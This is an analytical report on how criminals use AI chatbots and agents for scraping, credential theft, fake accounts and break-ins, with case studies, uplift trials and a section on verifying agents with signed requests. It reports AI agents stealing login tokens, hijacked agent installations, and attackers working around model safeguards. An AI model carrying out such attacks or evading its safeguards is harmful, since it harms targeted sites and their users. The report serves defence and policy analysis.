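AI companies publish most of the known cases, but they mainly see what people do with their own models. SiliconANGLE reports that Google observed suspected activity by an alleged China-linked group that ran freely downloadable models inside hacked cloud systems, where commercial AI providers couldn't monitor its requests. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, which "aren't typical misuse". The reports can therefore show that a type of misuse has happened, but not how common it is.

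A broader sample suggests that writing attack software is the most common use. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, 67.3 percent of the accounts, or about 560, used AI for offensive tools such as malware.

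The companies' descriptions of how attackers work have changed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) still found that they typically combined AI with traditional tools such as websites and social media accounts. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that AI had directly carried out or coordinated the work in most of its cyber cases. Attackers probably gave AI more to do over that year, but Anthropic's choice of notable cases may exaggerate the change.

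### Scraping

A scraping script needs instructions for each site's layout, and somebody has to repair them when the layout changes. Repairs are cheap for one large shop, where a single fix may cover millions of pages, but for 500 small suppliers, each with its own layout, they can cost more than the data is worth. An agent can look for the price on a page it has never seen, so it is better suited to scraping the small suppliers than the large shop.

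The clearest published case of AI operating a browser to scrape is of this kind. Anthropic banned a user who described himself as a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau and was buying goods with both civilian and military uses. He combined Claude with browser agents that collected prices from online marketplaces for roughly 40 items per tender and merged the results into his spreadsheets. This would have been tedious work for a clerk. The price collection was no different from ordinary comparison shopping, and the harm came from the buyer's plan to get around European trade controls. Anthropic notes that the activity was hard to detect because each request looked mundane by itself.

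In a second case, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, ran thirteen AI agents on a schedule to collect public material, including contract postings, from US military and government sites. The agents used crawlers that evaded anti-bot controls, and another AI system summarised and scored what they collected. Scripts could have done the downloading years ago, so the AI's more distinctive contribution was sorting the material, which would otherwise have required analysts.

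Scripts remain well suited to high-volume work. One operator linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. The operator used Claude, but an automated pipeline on ten rented servers did the downloading and searching. AI may have written the pipeline, but that is only an inference.

Models don't always help with scraping. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that users who were probably in China asked ChatGPT to propose a system to scrape "harmful" posts by "key persons" on social media. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing and managing data but no ideas for collecting it.

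### The hijacked OpenClaw installations

An attacker can also take over someone else's agent. Many people who installed OpenClaw left it reachable from the internet without a password. DataDome reports that criminals hijacked such installations and used them mainly to scrape product listings, prices and search results, mostly from travel and retail sites. It also reports that a notable share of the activity was attempted account takeovers and payment fraud.

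DataDome identified servers that appeared to be running OpenClaw, then looked for traffic from them on its customers' sites. The servers were spread around the world, with the largest concentration in South and Southeast Asia, and most were rented from budget cloud companies. This method can't show who was behind the traffic. An owner who told an agent to compare flight prices every hour might look much like a hijacker scraping the same pages.

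There is also little sign that the AI did the scraping, so its use here is only inferred. DataDome says the traffic closely resembled that of conventional bots, and only 10 percent of sessions attempted the checks that run as code in the page. An ordinary browser normally runs these automatically, so many of the sessions probably came from simple scripts. The hijackers may have valued the installations mainly as free computers.

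About half of the requests were scans for security flaws, which is hard to reconcile with scraping being the main purpose, unless DataDome judged purpose by something other than the number of requests. DataDome sells bot protection, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the threat, and it doesn't say how many servers or requests were involved. Its report is reasonable evidence that exposed agents sent abusive traffic, but not that they added much to the total.

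### Stolen passwords and stolen sessions

Agents can add little to credential stuffing, the testing of stolen passwords in bulk. The login form is the same for every account on a site, so a script can fill it in thousands of times without a model. An agent may get past more of the checks around the form, but by the cost calculation it would have to do much better than a script to be worth using. In DataDome's figures, credential stuffing was flat over the year to June 2026. Neither Google's May 2026 report on AI threats nor OpenAI's June report describes an agent doing it.

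The nearest case involves AI writing a script. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes a user who had Claude help develop tools to collect leaked usernames and passwords for security cameras and get into the devices. This was credential stuffing in the strict sense only if the logins had leaked from another service.

AI may also help thieves get past two-factor authentication. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that criminals planned a mass attack with a script that exploited a previously unknown flaw to bypass it on a popular administration tool. The script worked only for someone who already had a valid password. Google alerted the software's maker and may have prevented the attack. Google is highly confident that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the script, partly because the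 code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. This evidence is strong but circumstantial, because Google didn't see anyone using the model.

Agents have had a larger role once attackers are inside a company's systems. In one theft, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. A login token keeps a user signed in, so a thief who has one may not need the password or the second factor. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all the work. The agents ran commands and wrote scripts rather than operating a browser. Each company's systems were different, which gives an agent an advantage over a fixed script.

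Other account thieves used AI to build their tools. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage ran a platform of automated browsers that took over WhatsApp accounts and exported their conversations. Its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. Anthropic says AI ran much of the group's wider operation. But it describes the WhatsApp platform as built around an existing automation library, so AI's role in the takeovers is less clear.

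### Fake accounts

The largest case of fake accounts in these reports involved no AI. In October 2025, police arrested a Latvian group that rented out phone numbers from 1,200 devices holding 40,000 SIM cards. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape. How encryption, proxies and AI are expanding cybercrime* (2026) reports that customers used the service to create more than 49 million online accounts. That is over 1,200 accounts per card, although the group may have replaced cards over time.

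An agent could fill in the sign-up forms but couldn't supply the phone numbers. Sites ask for a phone number because it is harder to get in bulk than an email address, and the Latvian group's business depended on that difficulty.

Google Threat Intelligence Group also describes a China-linked group that tried to use a public script, rather than an agent, to register premium AI accounts and immediately cancel them. The script supposedly also handles the CAPTCHA and the text-message check, but Google doesn't say whether it worked. Attackers want such accounts because they can use up free trials and switch to a new account when the provider bans one.

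AI companies are also targets of bulk registration. Anthropic accuses operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba of using more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, at a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 per account. Anthropic competes with Alibaba, so it has an interest in making the accusation. Anthropic says sellers of this kind of access rely on false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen keys, none of which requires an agent.

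AI adds more once the accounts exist and have to behave like people. In the operation that Security Boulevard describes, Claude decided whether each of more than 100 social media accounts should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. Other software presumably carried out the actions. In a later case, a Turkish technology company used Claude to build the software that managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X, aimed mainly at Malaysian voters. The influence operators in OpenAI's June report similarly asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. Neither of these last two operations seems to have reached many real people.

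Fraud that depends on conversation has changed more. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that ran over 20 dating apps, presented them as fully human and used Claude to write as their members. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 fake members sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users, an average of up to 94 each. Conversations that long would be hard to sustain with scripted replies, and hiring people to write everything would be expensive. The studio still paid real people to make video calls and follow users on social media, because Claude couldn't provide that evidence that a member was human.

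### Tickets and scarce goods

Bulk buyers have used scripts for years because a script can complete a purchase faster than a person. When stock sells out in seconds, an agent's speed matters far more than its cost per success. If a purchase takes five steps and the model needs four seconds for each, the agent finishes in 20 seconds, while a script might finish in one. If tickets sell out in ten seconds, the agent gets none, even if its user would pay $25 for each success.

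An agent would be more useful for goods that sell slowly or in many places, such as a discontinued part that small shops occasionally restock. It could search shops that nobody had written a script for and judge whether a listing was for the right model. But a bulk buyer would still need payment cards, delivery addresses and enough accounts to get around purchase limits.

Neither Google's tracker nor OpenAI's June report includes a case of an agent buying up tickets or scarce goods. Akamai has warned that someone could trick shopping agents into doing this. The closest case in Anthropic's report is the Moscow procurement manager, who used agents to compare prices rather than to buy up stock. This is weak evidence that agents don't hoard, because a request to buy two tickets looks innocent to an AI company even if a reseller makes it 500 times from different accounts.

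Agents could also make shortages worse even if no one abuses them. If 50,000 fans each tell a personal agent to buy two tickets the moment sales open, the site will get a rush of traffic that looks like an attack, although every visit is for a real customer.

### If models become cheaper

An agent with a 0.2 percent success rate would match the script's $2 per success if its cost per attempt fell from $0.05 to $0.004, a 12.5-fold drop. But it could become worthwhile sooner. At $0.005 per attempt, a tenfold drop, the agent would find 2,000 accounts in the list of one million for $5,000. That is $3,000 more than the script costs, so the extra 1,000 accounts would cost $3 each instead of $48.

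Cheaper models reduce only part of the cost, however. Suppose $0.04 of the original $0.05 pays for the model and $0.01 pays for IP addresses, phone numbers and other supplies. Even if the model were free, each success would still cost $5.

Some attackers already pay nothing for their models because they steal API keys, the credentials that let a program use a paid service. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen keys. Attackers who use stolen keys give up the money they could get by selling them, but the victim pays for the usage. Estimates based on AI companies' prices will therefore overstate some attackers' costs.

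Europol expects criminals' use of agents to raise the threat from online fraud to "unprecedented levels", but in the same report it describes agents as still "a developing driver for crime". It gives more immediate examples of criminals using AI, such as help with coding and voice bots that screen potential victims before a person takes over the call.

### What a site can change

The attacker's profit depends on four things, and a site can influence all of them:

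profit = number of attempts × (success rate × value of a success − cost per attempt)

Rate limits reduce the number of attempts, puzzles and proof-of-work raise the cost of each attempt, and a second factor lowers the success rate. These measures don't affect scripts and agents equally. The table below applies two of them to the password example, assuming that the script's operator pays a solving service 1 cent per puzzle and that the agent solves puzzles itself at no extra cost.

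| Measure | Script's cost per success | Agent's cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 | $25 |
| Puzzle at every login | $12 | $25 |
| Second factor that stops nine in ten successes | $20 | $250 |
| Both | $120 | $250 |

The puzzle makes the script six times as expensive but doesn't change the agent's cost. With a puzzle alone, the agent costs about twice as much as the script, down from more than twelve times as much. A site that relies on harder and harder puzzles could therefore push attackers towards agents. The second factor makes both tools ten times as expensive, since a correct password is no longer enough for either.

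A site can also make a stolen account less valuable, for example by asking for more proof of identity before anyone changes the delivery address or spends stored credit. If that cut the average value of an account to $1, neither tool would make a profit, even with no other defence. The check would inconvenience fewer customers than a puzzle at every login, because those who only browse or reorder to their usual address would rarely notice it.

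## What people with little technical skill have managed to do

Police and security companies have described several attacks in which AI helped somebody with little formal training. Most of the attackers had more skill than the headlines suggested, and the best-documented attack succeeded only against poorly protected systems. In a controlled trial with 157 people, 2025 chatbots gave novices no statistically clear advantage. But in 2026, AI agents solved each of the same exercises in under an hour, so the trial probably understates what a beginner can do now.

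### What an attack requires

A low-skill actor is someone who could not have built their tools without help. Besides skill, an attack on a website takes time, some money, a target with a weakness and, in many cases, stolen data such as passwords.

A chatbot can write a program or explain an error message, so an attacker needs less skill and time and may not have to pay a programmer. It can help find a weakness in a site, but it can't create one where the site is well protected. It also can't supply a stranger's password, which the attacker still has to buy, steal or guess.

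Uplift is how much more a person achieves with AI than with the other resources available to them, including search engines, friends and ready-made criminal tools. Suppose a beginner breaks into three sites with a program a chatbot wrote, but could have broken into two with a tool from a criminal forum. The uplift is one site, even though AI wrote all the code.

### Three cases involving Japanese teenagers

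In 2025, Tokyo police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 on suspicion of fraudulently opening lines with the phone company Rakuten Mobile. The Japan Times reports that, according to police, the boys obtained at least 2,500 lines in about six months from December 2023 and sold them for about ¥7.5 million in cryptocurrency. The arrests covered 105 of the lines. The boys had made a program that logged in with other people's passwords and ordered the lines.

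They had bought the passwords from someone they met on a messaging app, and police found about 3.3 billion pairs of usernames and passwords on their computers. The newspaper reports only that the program "used ChatGPT", so it is unclear whether the chatbot helped to write the program or the program called it while running. The first is more likely, because a script can log in and place an order without a model.

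The boys' earlier training is unknown, so AI may have supplied skills they lacked. One of them said he wanted to attract attention on social media with a sophisticated scheme.

The second case involved a much more experienced programmer. Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) describes a boy accused of taking about 7.25 million membership records from the internet café chain Kaikatsu Club in January 2025. Police say he used ChatGPT to create the program for the attack, and he has admitted the charges. He had been programming since elementary school and had won an award in a cybersecurity competition, so he might well have managed the attack without a chatbot, though perhaps more slowly.

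In the third case, a 15-year-old allegedly cancelled the subscriptions of 46,812 members of Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service (IBTimes UK, *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts*, 2026). The service then had to suspend operations temporarily. According to Automaton's *15-year-old arrested in Japan over alleged cyberattacks on Bandai Namco*, he had taught himself to code from about the fourth grade, so he had around five years of practice. He found the flaw himself and then used ChatGPT to write the attack program.

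Bandai Namco, which owns the service, blocked his access during the attack. He got around the block with an old method that doesn't require AI, and continued the attack.

### More than 600 firewalls

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes the best-documented case. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries. These devices control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet.

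The owners of the FortiGate devices had left the login pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second factor. The attacker did not exploit any flaw in the FortiGate software.

AWS found that the attacker had used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks, write tools and generate commands. The amount of custom software would normally suggest a well-funded team of developers, but its quality was lower than such a team would produce. One tool, for example, worked for the attacker's purpose but failed in unusual situations.

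Once inside, the attacker got complete databases of login credentials from several organisations and also went after backup systems, which AWS considers a possible step towards ransomware. Where defences were stronger, the attacker largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. The attacker wrote in their notes that targets had installed security updates or closed the connections the attacks needed, that some flaws didn't apply to the targets' systems, and that one victim's key systems were "well-protected". The AI's instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled to adapt them when conditions differed from the plan, and generally moved on to an easier target.

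News coverage made the attacker seem less skilled than the evidence indicates. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* uses the term "low-skilled", and CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* puts AWS's word "unsophisticated" in the headline. In its detailed assessment, AWS rated the attacker's ability "low-to-medium", and the attacker could already run standard attack tools.

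AWS could describe the failures because the attacker had left plans and notes on a publicly accessible server. The plans and notes show how heavily the attacker relied on AI, but not how many firewalls the same person would have broken into without it.

### A "non-specialist" with three years' experience

In October 2026, South Korean police announced the arrest of seven people over the theft of 8.2 million records from about 90 organisations, including hospitals and private schools. *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취* ("'Anyone can hack' becomes reality… Non-specialist steals 8.2 million personal records with AI"; 유, 2026) describes the alleged ringleader as someone who had not studied IT.

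That is accurate but misleading. The 32-year-old had studied arts and sports and told police he had learned from YouTube videos and blogs. But 何 (2026) reports in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* that he had also carried out simulated attacks for a security company from 2019 to 2022.

The case is more informative about speed. The attacks began in September 2025, and the ringleader adopted AI agents at the end of August 2026. In the next 44 days, he broke into 60 organisations. That leaves about 30 for the previous year, so his rate rose roughly 16-fold, from 2.5 a month to about 41.

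The increase was so large and sudden that AI probably explains much of it. Police said an operation of this size used to require a hacking group. But AI may not account for all of the increase. He also had another year of practice by then, and he may have worked longer hours or chosen easier targets. Police may also have found fewer of the earlier victims.

Breaking into more organisations didn't necessarily bring in much money. The group demanded a combined 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 of the organisations, an average of around $7,200 each, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026).

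A separate series of attacks on South Korean banks may be a better example of AI making up for missing skill. CrowdStrike, a company that sells protection against such attacks, says the suspect, who may be a 26-year-old in China, probably couldn't have carried out the campaign without AI (The Straits Times, *South Korea, Japan buffeted by hacks as AI lowers bar for cybercriminals*, 2026). Police were still examining whether the attacker was one person or an organised group (Lee, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, 2026).

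The banks' defences may have mattered too. Park (2026) reports in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* that regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they reviewed, or 23 percent.

### Which part did AI supply?

| Case | Attacker's known skill | Passwords | Target's weakness | AI's likely contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakuten Mobile | Unknown | Bought | Stolen passwords were apparently enough to order lines | Help with writing the program |
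| Kaikatsu Club | Competition award | None reported | Flaw in the app's server | Help with writing the program |
| Bandai Channel | About five years of coding | None reported | Flaw he found himself | Help with writing the program |
| FortiGate | Could run standard attack tools | Common or reused | Exposed logins without a second factor | Tools, plans and commands |
| Seoul | Three years of simulated attacks | None reported | Flaws in websites | Many more attacks in less time |

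AI mainly wrote code and saved the attackers time. In the Rakuten case, the program would have been useless without stolen passwords, which the AI didn't supply. In the FortiGate case, requiring a second factor at each login would have blocked most of the break-ins, however good the AI's code was.

Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026) reports that Australian police allege a chatbot gave the suspect "coaching" as well as code. Coaching could matter more to a beginner, who may not know what to ask for or what to do with a program.

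None of these accounts mentions AI solving a CAPTCHA or avoiding a bot check. They are evidence about AI's help with break-ins generally, and only indirectly about its help in getting past anti-bot controls.

### What happened when researchers tested novices

The best way to measure uplift is to give AI to a randomly chosen half of a group and compare the two halves. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes such an experiment, conducted for the research organisation RAND at the request of the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people with different levels of skill attempted three multi-stage simulated attacks. The tasks covered networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half the participants could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude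 Opus 4.1.

On the easiest attack, the completion rate with access to AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among participants with a technical background. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. None of these differences was statistically significant, so chance could explain them.

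A small trial can easily miss a useful effect. In an invented example, 8 of 40 novices succeed without AI and 15 of another 40 succeed with it. The difference is 17.5 points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −2 to +37 points, so AI might have made no difference or nearly tripled the success rate.

The speed comparison is also flawed because it includes only people who finished. If AI helped some weaker participants finish, the finishers with AI were a different mix of people from the finishers without it.

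Almost nobody in the trial completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. The chatbots of 2025 therefore didn't make those attacks easy, but too few people succeeded to tell whether the chatbots gave them a small advantage.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as help with getting started, through some combination of basic skills and motivation. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40 percent of those (about a fifth of all participants with AI) needed three or more follow-ups. The models' safeguards therefore slowed some people down.

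### The same tasks, with agents

RAND then gave the same exercises to Anthropic's coding agent, using two models available in April 2026 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agent solved every exercise in less than an hour, including those that nearly all the human participants had failed to solve with up to eight hours. The total cost was less than $20. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

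This is strong evidence that the technology had changed, but it doesn't measure how much the technology helps novices, because the researchers ran the agent themselves and had no comparison group. A beginner might have trouble installing it or not notice when it had gone wrong. The models were also newer than those in the trial and worked as agents instead of chatbots, so the result can't show how much each change contributed.

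But a user's skill matters less when the agent does nearly all the work. People in the first study had to understand the chatbot's advice and carry it out, while the agent in the second could run a command, read the error message and try again.

Sperisen and colleagues point out that the exercises also had no defenders trying to detect or stop the attack. Someone attacking a real company also has to find a suitable target, avoid being caught and turn the access into money. Defenders can use AI too, which this kind of test doesn't measure.

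### Evidence from contests and smaller studies

Results from a hacking competition suggest that AI helps experts more than beginners. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a contest run by the training company Hack The Box, which compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. Experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less skilled teams did less well.

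Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a hacking contest in which teams had 72 hours to attempt 36 challenges, and reports that the AI teams completed more of them overall. But teams registered as either AI or human-only instead of being randomly assigned, so those with AI may have differed in ability or motivation. The less skilled teams also weren't necessarily novices, since complete beginners seldom enter such contests.

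This makes the contest hard to compare with RAND's trial, in which novices seemed to gain more than technical participants. The difference may depend on how hard the task is. A little guidance can be enough if the task is almost within a beginner's reach, but with a harder task, only an expert may be able to recognise that the AI is following a hopeless plan.

*Decompiling the Synergy: How Humans and AI Team Up in Reverse Engineering* (2025), a study of people working out what a program does without seeing its original code, supports this explanation. It found that novices with AI understood programs as well as experts did. But AI was least useful for finding security flaws, because false alarms reduced people's trust and performance.

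The most detailed account of a beginner's progress, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), follows a single computer science student who had never done any hacking. Over almost a year, she used an AI agent system on practice tasks and then on five challenges from an Austrian national competition. Schachner and Wachter compared her results with survey answers from 29 people who had attempted the competition's challenges.

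Schachner and Wachter concluded that the AI made it easier for the student to start because it gave her an overview and some structure, which fits the RAND finding about early stages. But the student was one of the two researchers and had about six years' experience running computer systems. The researchers didn't do a statistical test because one person can't represent novices in general.

Other research is even less relevant to the question. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) tested defensive tasks, asking 34 people to recognise phishing emails and 24 to spot intrusions in network records. Everyone worked first without AI and then with it, so any improvement could be partly due to practice. CyLab's *Skill or Shortcut* uses six years of records from a student hacking platform. Solving patterns there began to change in 2023, but the records can't prove that AI caused the change.

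None of these studies tested anti-bot controls. Researchers have measured how well agents solve CAPTCHAs, but not how much an agent helps a beginner compared with the alternatives. A fair comparison group would have access to CAPTCHA-solving services, because otherwise researchers might credit AI with an ability that beginners could already buy.

### Had ready-made tools already lowered the barrier?

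Beginners were using other people's attack tools decades before ChatGPT. Hughes, Collier and Thomas explain in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) that sellers later began to rent out complete services, so customers no longer had to run the tools themselves. Someone who wants to knock a website offline can pay for an attack without understanding how it works. If AI gives that person a program that does the same thing, it may add almost nothing to what they could already do.

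To see whether AI had changed this, Hughes and colleagues collected 97,895 discussions from cybercrime forums, dating from November 2022 to December 2025. They analysed 3,203 of them closely and read many more. AI coding tools helped low-skilled users little compared with ready-made scripts. People who could already program found AI useful, but mostly for ordinary software tasks.

One reason is that a beginner may not be able to tell why a generated program fails. A script that hundreds of people have used is more likely to work. Forum users also complained that ways around the safeguards of mainstream models stopped working within days or weeks, and that the unrestricted models they could run themselves were worse. Many newcomers valued the forums for company and status, which a chatbot couldn't give them.

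Forum posts are an imperfect guide to what criminals do, because someone with a profitable AI method has a good reason to keep it quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that sharing a working method would bring its inventor status and customers, and that forum users do openly share ways of using AI for spam and romance scams. Their argument is reasonable for the forums but weaker for organised groups and lone attackers who never post there.

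Hughes and colleagues later added discussions up to July 2026. By then, many forum users had adopted Anthropic's Claude for coding, but newcomers still complained that they needed expertise to get anything useful out of it. Others announced that they had finished a project with AI, but then found they couldn't make money from it.

The RAND agent test is the strongest evidence on the other side. Sperisen and colleagues argue that unskilled attackers used to need a more skilled person's code even to exploit a known flaw, but an agent can now write and run that code on request. Hughes and colleagues are sceptical of laboratory demonstrations in general, because experienced researchers with good equipment can do things that ordinary criminals can't. This objection is weaker here because RAND used a publicly available product, simple instructions and less than $20 of computing.

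Ready-made tools work well against something that thousands of organisations use, such as a common firewall with a weak password, but are less useful against a system that only one company has. The Rakuten and Bandai programs each had to fit a particular company's system, so the attackers probably couldn't have downloaded them. AI could help beginners most against systems like these, because they would otherwise have to learn programming or hire a programmer.

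The evidence on the chatbots of 2025 favours the sceptics. Novices in the trial made little measurable gain, and forum users mostly preferred existing scripts. The sceptics' case is weaker for the agents of 2026, which can do much of the work that beginners used to get wrong. But no published trial has yet tested novices using such agents, and few public cases clearly involve a novice attacker.

### The attackers nobody hears about

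Known cases are a poor sample of all attempts because they include only attackers whom somebody caught or noticed. Many of those attackers made themselves easy to find. The Kaikatsu suspect announced his attack in advance and reported on it live on social media. Police linked him to the attack while investigating another group of minors. The FortiGate attacker left unencrypted plans and stolen data where Amazon could find them.

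Careful attackers are less likely to appear in the news. Some may be experts who use AI to work faster, and others may be beginners who got good advice from AI on staying hidden. The missing cases could therefore make AI's effect on beginners look either larger or smaller than it is.

Failures are even harder to see. Suppose 1,000 beginners ask a chatbot to help them attack a website. Ten succeed, the other 990 give up, and police arrest two of the ten. The public hears about two successful attacks and nothing about the 990 failures. If the same people would have managed five attacks without AI, AI has doubled the number, but nobody could tell this from the arrests alone.

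The use of AI in a case is also weak evidence that it mattered. If 80 percent of young programmers use chatbots for everyday coding, then about 80 percent of the young hackers police arrest will probably have used one too, even if the chatbots made no difference to any of the attacks.

Publicity adds another bias, because a headline about a 15-year-old who used ChatGPT attracts more readers than one about a 15-year-old who had practiced coding for five years. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies also have an incentive to present small experiments by criminals as a major trend. CrowdStrike and Amazon may be right about the attackers they investigated, but neither company publishes a comparable account of the beginners who used AI and failed.

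## How sites verify agents and limit the damage

An AI agent can now prove which company operates it by adding a cryptographic signature to its requests. Few agents did this in late 2026, and a signature doesn't show whether the person using the agent has permission to use an account or has good intentions. So sites also need protections that work regardless of who is visiting, such as requiring confirmation before a payment goes through.

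### Why a name proves nothing

A program that requests a web page can send a name identifying itself. Whoever runs the program chooses that name, so an attacker can give a script the name of ChatGPT's page fetcher. HUMAN Security found that many requests naming ChatGPT, Mistral or Perplexity bots didn't come from those companies' infrastructure. Some sites exempt well-known AI bots from rate limits and other checks, which gives attackers a reason to use their names.

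*Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a case found by Cequence, a company that sells bot defences. Over one week in October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 credential-stuffing visits falsely using the name of a popular consumer AI agent. All of them went to the sign-in page and returned errors, so the false name apparently didn't get the attackers into any accounts. That was about one and a half times the number of genuine agent visits Cequence counted across five industries that week.

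Other impostors look for secrets that site owners have left exposed. *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials* (Ahmed, 2026) describes one scanner that used the names of 32 AI bots while searching for passwords, private keys and cloud configuration files.

Impersonation was still a small part of AI traffic in early 2026. DataDome's *Businesses struggle to identify AI agent traffic* (2026) counts 16.4 million requests impersonating Meta's training crawler in January and February, and 7.9 million impersonating ChatGPT's page fetcher. Together they equal about 0.3 percent of the 7.9 billion AI requests DataDome recorded in those months. Perplexity's crawler had the highest rate of impersonation, at nearly 2.4 percent.

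DataDome reports that impersonation rose 45 percent between February and July. For programs that act on a user's prompt, the rate rose from about 1.4 to 5.6 percent, presumably of the requests that used their names. All these figures leave out impostors that DataDome didn't recognise.

Genuine agents often cause the opposite problem by not identifying themselves. In September, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, a telecom company began receiving automated visits that looked like an ordinary desktop browser. Within three weeks, this traffic had grown from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in, reviewed bills and put phones in carts. Cequence could tell that one operator was behind them because almost all of them switched to a new browser version within 48 hours, while the telecom company's customers took about two weeks.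 The company let the visits continue and monitored them.

Arkose Labs found that 97.7 percent of legitimate agent sessions on banking, gaming, technology and travel sites between July and September 2026 carried no verified identity, Lagonsin reports. A site that refused every unverified agent would have turned away nearly all legitimate sessions.

By Arkose's own judgment, 77.4 percent of AI agent sessions were legitimate, compared with 7.9 percent of sessions by known bots. Suspicious behavior was a poor indicator of an attack. The personal agent Instinct used techniques common among attackers, so 96.8 percent of its sessions appeared to be medium or high risk, but Arkose didn't link any of them to an attack.

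### How a signed agent identifies itself

A signed agent is one whose requests carry a cryptographic signature that identifies its operator. The main protocol for this is Web Bot Auth, which, as Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, puts it, saves a site from having to take the sender's word. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft, which works as follows:

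1. The operator creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page, it uses the private key to compute a signature. The signature covers the name of the site it is visiting, the address of the operator's public key, and an expiry time.
3. The site gets the public key from that address, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and checks the signature. The public key can check a signature but can't create one.
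4. If the signature is valid, the site knows which operator's key produced it and applies its own policy. It might admit the agent, limit how many requests it can make, or refuse it.

Sites can already check a bot's IP address against a list its operator publishes, but many operators rent addresses from cloud companies, so it can be hard to tell who is using a given address. A signature doesn't depend on the address, and it doesn't require the operator to have a prior agreement with each site, as a shared password would.

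In its simplest form, the signature covers the site but not the particular page or action, so anyone who intercepts it can reuse it on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours and suggest that agents also sign the specific page they request.

If someone steals the private key, the operator can remove the matching public key from its website, but sites that saved a copy of the public key will keep accepting requests signed with the stolen key until that copy expires. The draft's sample settings let a site keep a copy for a day.

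Meunier and Major stress that a site cannot tell from an unsigned request whether the visitor is automated or human. This matters because most agents, like people's browsers, don't sign their requests in this way.

### A standard still in progress

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group for it that October. According to the charter page, IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, the group planned to submit its main specifications for approval in April 2026 and its operating advice in August. It is well behind schedule, because it didn't adopt the draft by Meunier (Cloudflare) and Major (Google) until 1 September.

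Companies haven't waited for the final version. In *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, Rijo (2026) reports that Meta began signing some requests from Muse around 12 October. The evidence comes from a DataDome researcher who noticed a relatively small number of signatures in traffic. Meta hadn't announced them. Arkose's data ended before this test began, so the share of agents with a verified identity may have risen a little since.

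Under its charter, the group won't try to authenticate the user behind an agent, define a vocabulary for bots' intentions, rate their reputations or find bots that don't take part. It has also promised to consider the standard's effects on the openness of the web.

That promise responds to the risk that a site could admit only people and signed bots from large companies, shutting out a journalist's small, harmless research program. Noble (2026) defends automated access to public information as a central benefit of an open internet in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The Web Bot Auth draft doesn't require sites to treat unsigned visitors differently, but it can't stop them from doing so.

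### The payment networks' schemes

Card networks have a stronger incentive to identify agents because someone has to bear the loss when a purchase goes wrong. Mastercard's chief digital officer says in Digital Commerce 360 (2025) that a merchant needs to know whether the agent is legitimate, whether the customer authorised the purchase, and whether the agent followed the customer's instructions.

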